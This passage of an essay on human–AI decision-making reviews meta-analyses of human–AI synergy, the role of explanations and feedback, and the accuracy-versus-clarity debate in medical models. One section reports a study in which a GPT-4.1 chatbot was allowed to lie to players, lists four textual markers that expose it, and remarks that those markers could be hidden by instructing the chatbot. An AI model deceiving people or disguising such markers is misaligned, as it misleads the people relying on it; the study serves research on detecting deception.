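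The combination beat both people and the AI when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

A weaker model can increase synergy without improving decisions, because synergy is measured against whichever is more accurate alone, the person or the model. In the email illustration, people using the opaque model reach 81% accuracy, one point above the model's own 80%. People using the marker model, which is 69% accurate alone, also reach 81%, but synergy is five points because the baseline is now the unaided person's 76%. A buyer should therefore compare the joint accuracy of the two systems, not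 their synergy.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and suggest a reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026). Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers, so most participants had no chance to learn when an explanation was a sign that the AI was right.

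With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and it is based on only 24 effect sizes. None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so the difference may come from other differences between the studies.

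If Berger and colleagues are right, markers should help most in jobs where people soon learn whether their decisions were correct. A dermatologist who sees the biopsy result can learn which of the system's criteria to doubt. But an editor rarely finds out who wrote a review, and a judge sees how people behave only if they are released. The volunteers who classified emails and birds never learned whether they were right, so those experiments may understate how much markers can help experienced users.

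Results for newer systems are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. This time, working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation.

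People also did better, by both measures, when they and the AI handled different parts of the task. Marker-based classifiers suit this division because an EEG reader can score the markers and leave the arithmetic to a formula, as Dawes recommended. But the review excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so its results don't show how well that approach works.

### Four markers of a lying chatbot

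In some tasks, people overlook markers that would help them. For *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) set up a detective game at an Italian science festival. Each player could ask two chatbots up to four questions each about a fictional crime. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but one was instructed to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. The player then chose which one to shut off.

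Players identified the deceptive chatbot in 56.6% of 415 completed games, compared with 50% for guessing. A logistic regression identified it 75.6% of the time using four markers: the length of the answers and how often they contained hedging words, question marks and ellipses. The deceptive chatbot hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and asked three times as many questions back. Picking the chatbot that wrote fewer words was correct 60.8% of the time.

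Most players looked for contradictions instead. In about two thirds of games they asked both chatbots much the same questions, which made no clear difference to their success. Players who accused a chatbot directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the others.

A player who copied the classifier would gain 19 points. But Candussio and colleagues didn't show players the marker counts, so we don't know how many would have used them. The comparison also favours the classifier, which learned from hundreds of games with known answers, while the players had no training. The markers may also be easy to hide, since anyone can instruct a chatbot to write longer answers and stop asking questions. The game is a promising place to test a marker display, but these results don't show that one would work.

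### The case for putting accuracy first

Some writers think it is a mistake to prefer a clear model when an opaque one is more accurate. London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) is a standard reference for this position. It discusses a demanding idea of explanation, in which a system justifies its advice by showing how it follows from the field's known causes and principles.

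Medicine often can't meet that standard. Doctors have prescribed effective drugs for decades without knowing how they work, because trials showed that patients got better. On the accuracy-first view, doctors should be equally willing to use a well-tested opaque model. If it detects 90% of melanomas and a clear model detects 85%, choosing the clear one means missing 50 more of every thousand melanomas.

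One reply is that the figure of 50 cancers assumes doctors always follow the model. In the first melanoma study, r − w was about 43 percentage points for clinicians who saw only the diagnosis. At that rate, a model that is five points more accurate improves their decisions by about two points, and a clearer model could make up the difference by changing how they respond. The comparison with drugs supports this reply. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, and the equivalent for a diagnostic model is a trial of doctors using it rather than a test on stored images.

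Someone who favors the more accurate model could reply that the doctor is then the problem. In the first melanoma study, removing the clinicians would have improved accuracy more than any explanation did.

That argument is strong for a narrow task such as sorting 200 images into two classes. It is weaker when the person knows things the model doesn't, like the judge who reads the police officer's account or the doctor who remembers what a mole looked like last year. It doesn't apply where the law requires a person to decide. And, as Rudin argues, a clear model may be just as accurate as a less clear one when the data are noisy enough for many models to predict equally well.

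Those who put accuracy first are right to ask advocates of a less accurate marker-based model for evidence. The advocates need to show that users actually correct the model's mistakes, not just that they could, and that they do so often enough to make up for the lost accuracy.
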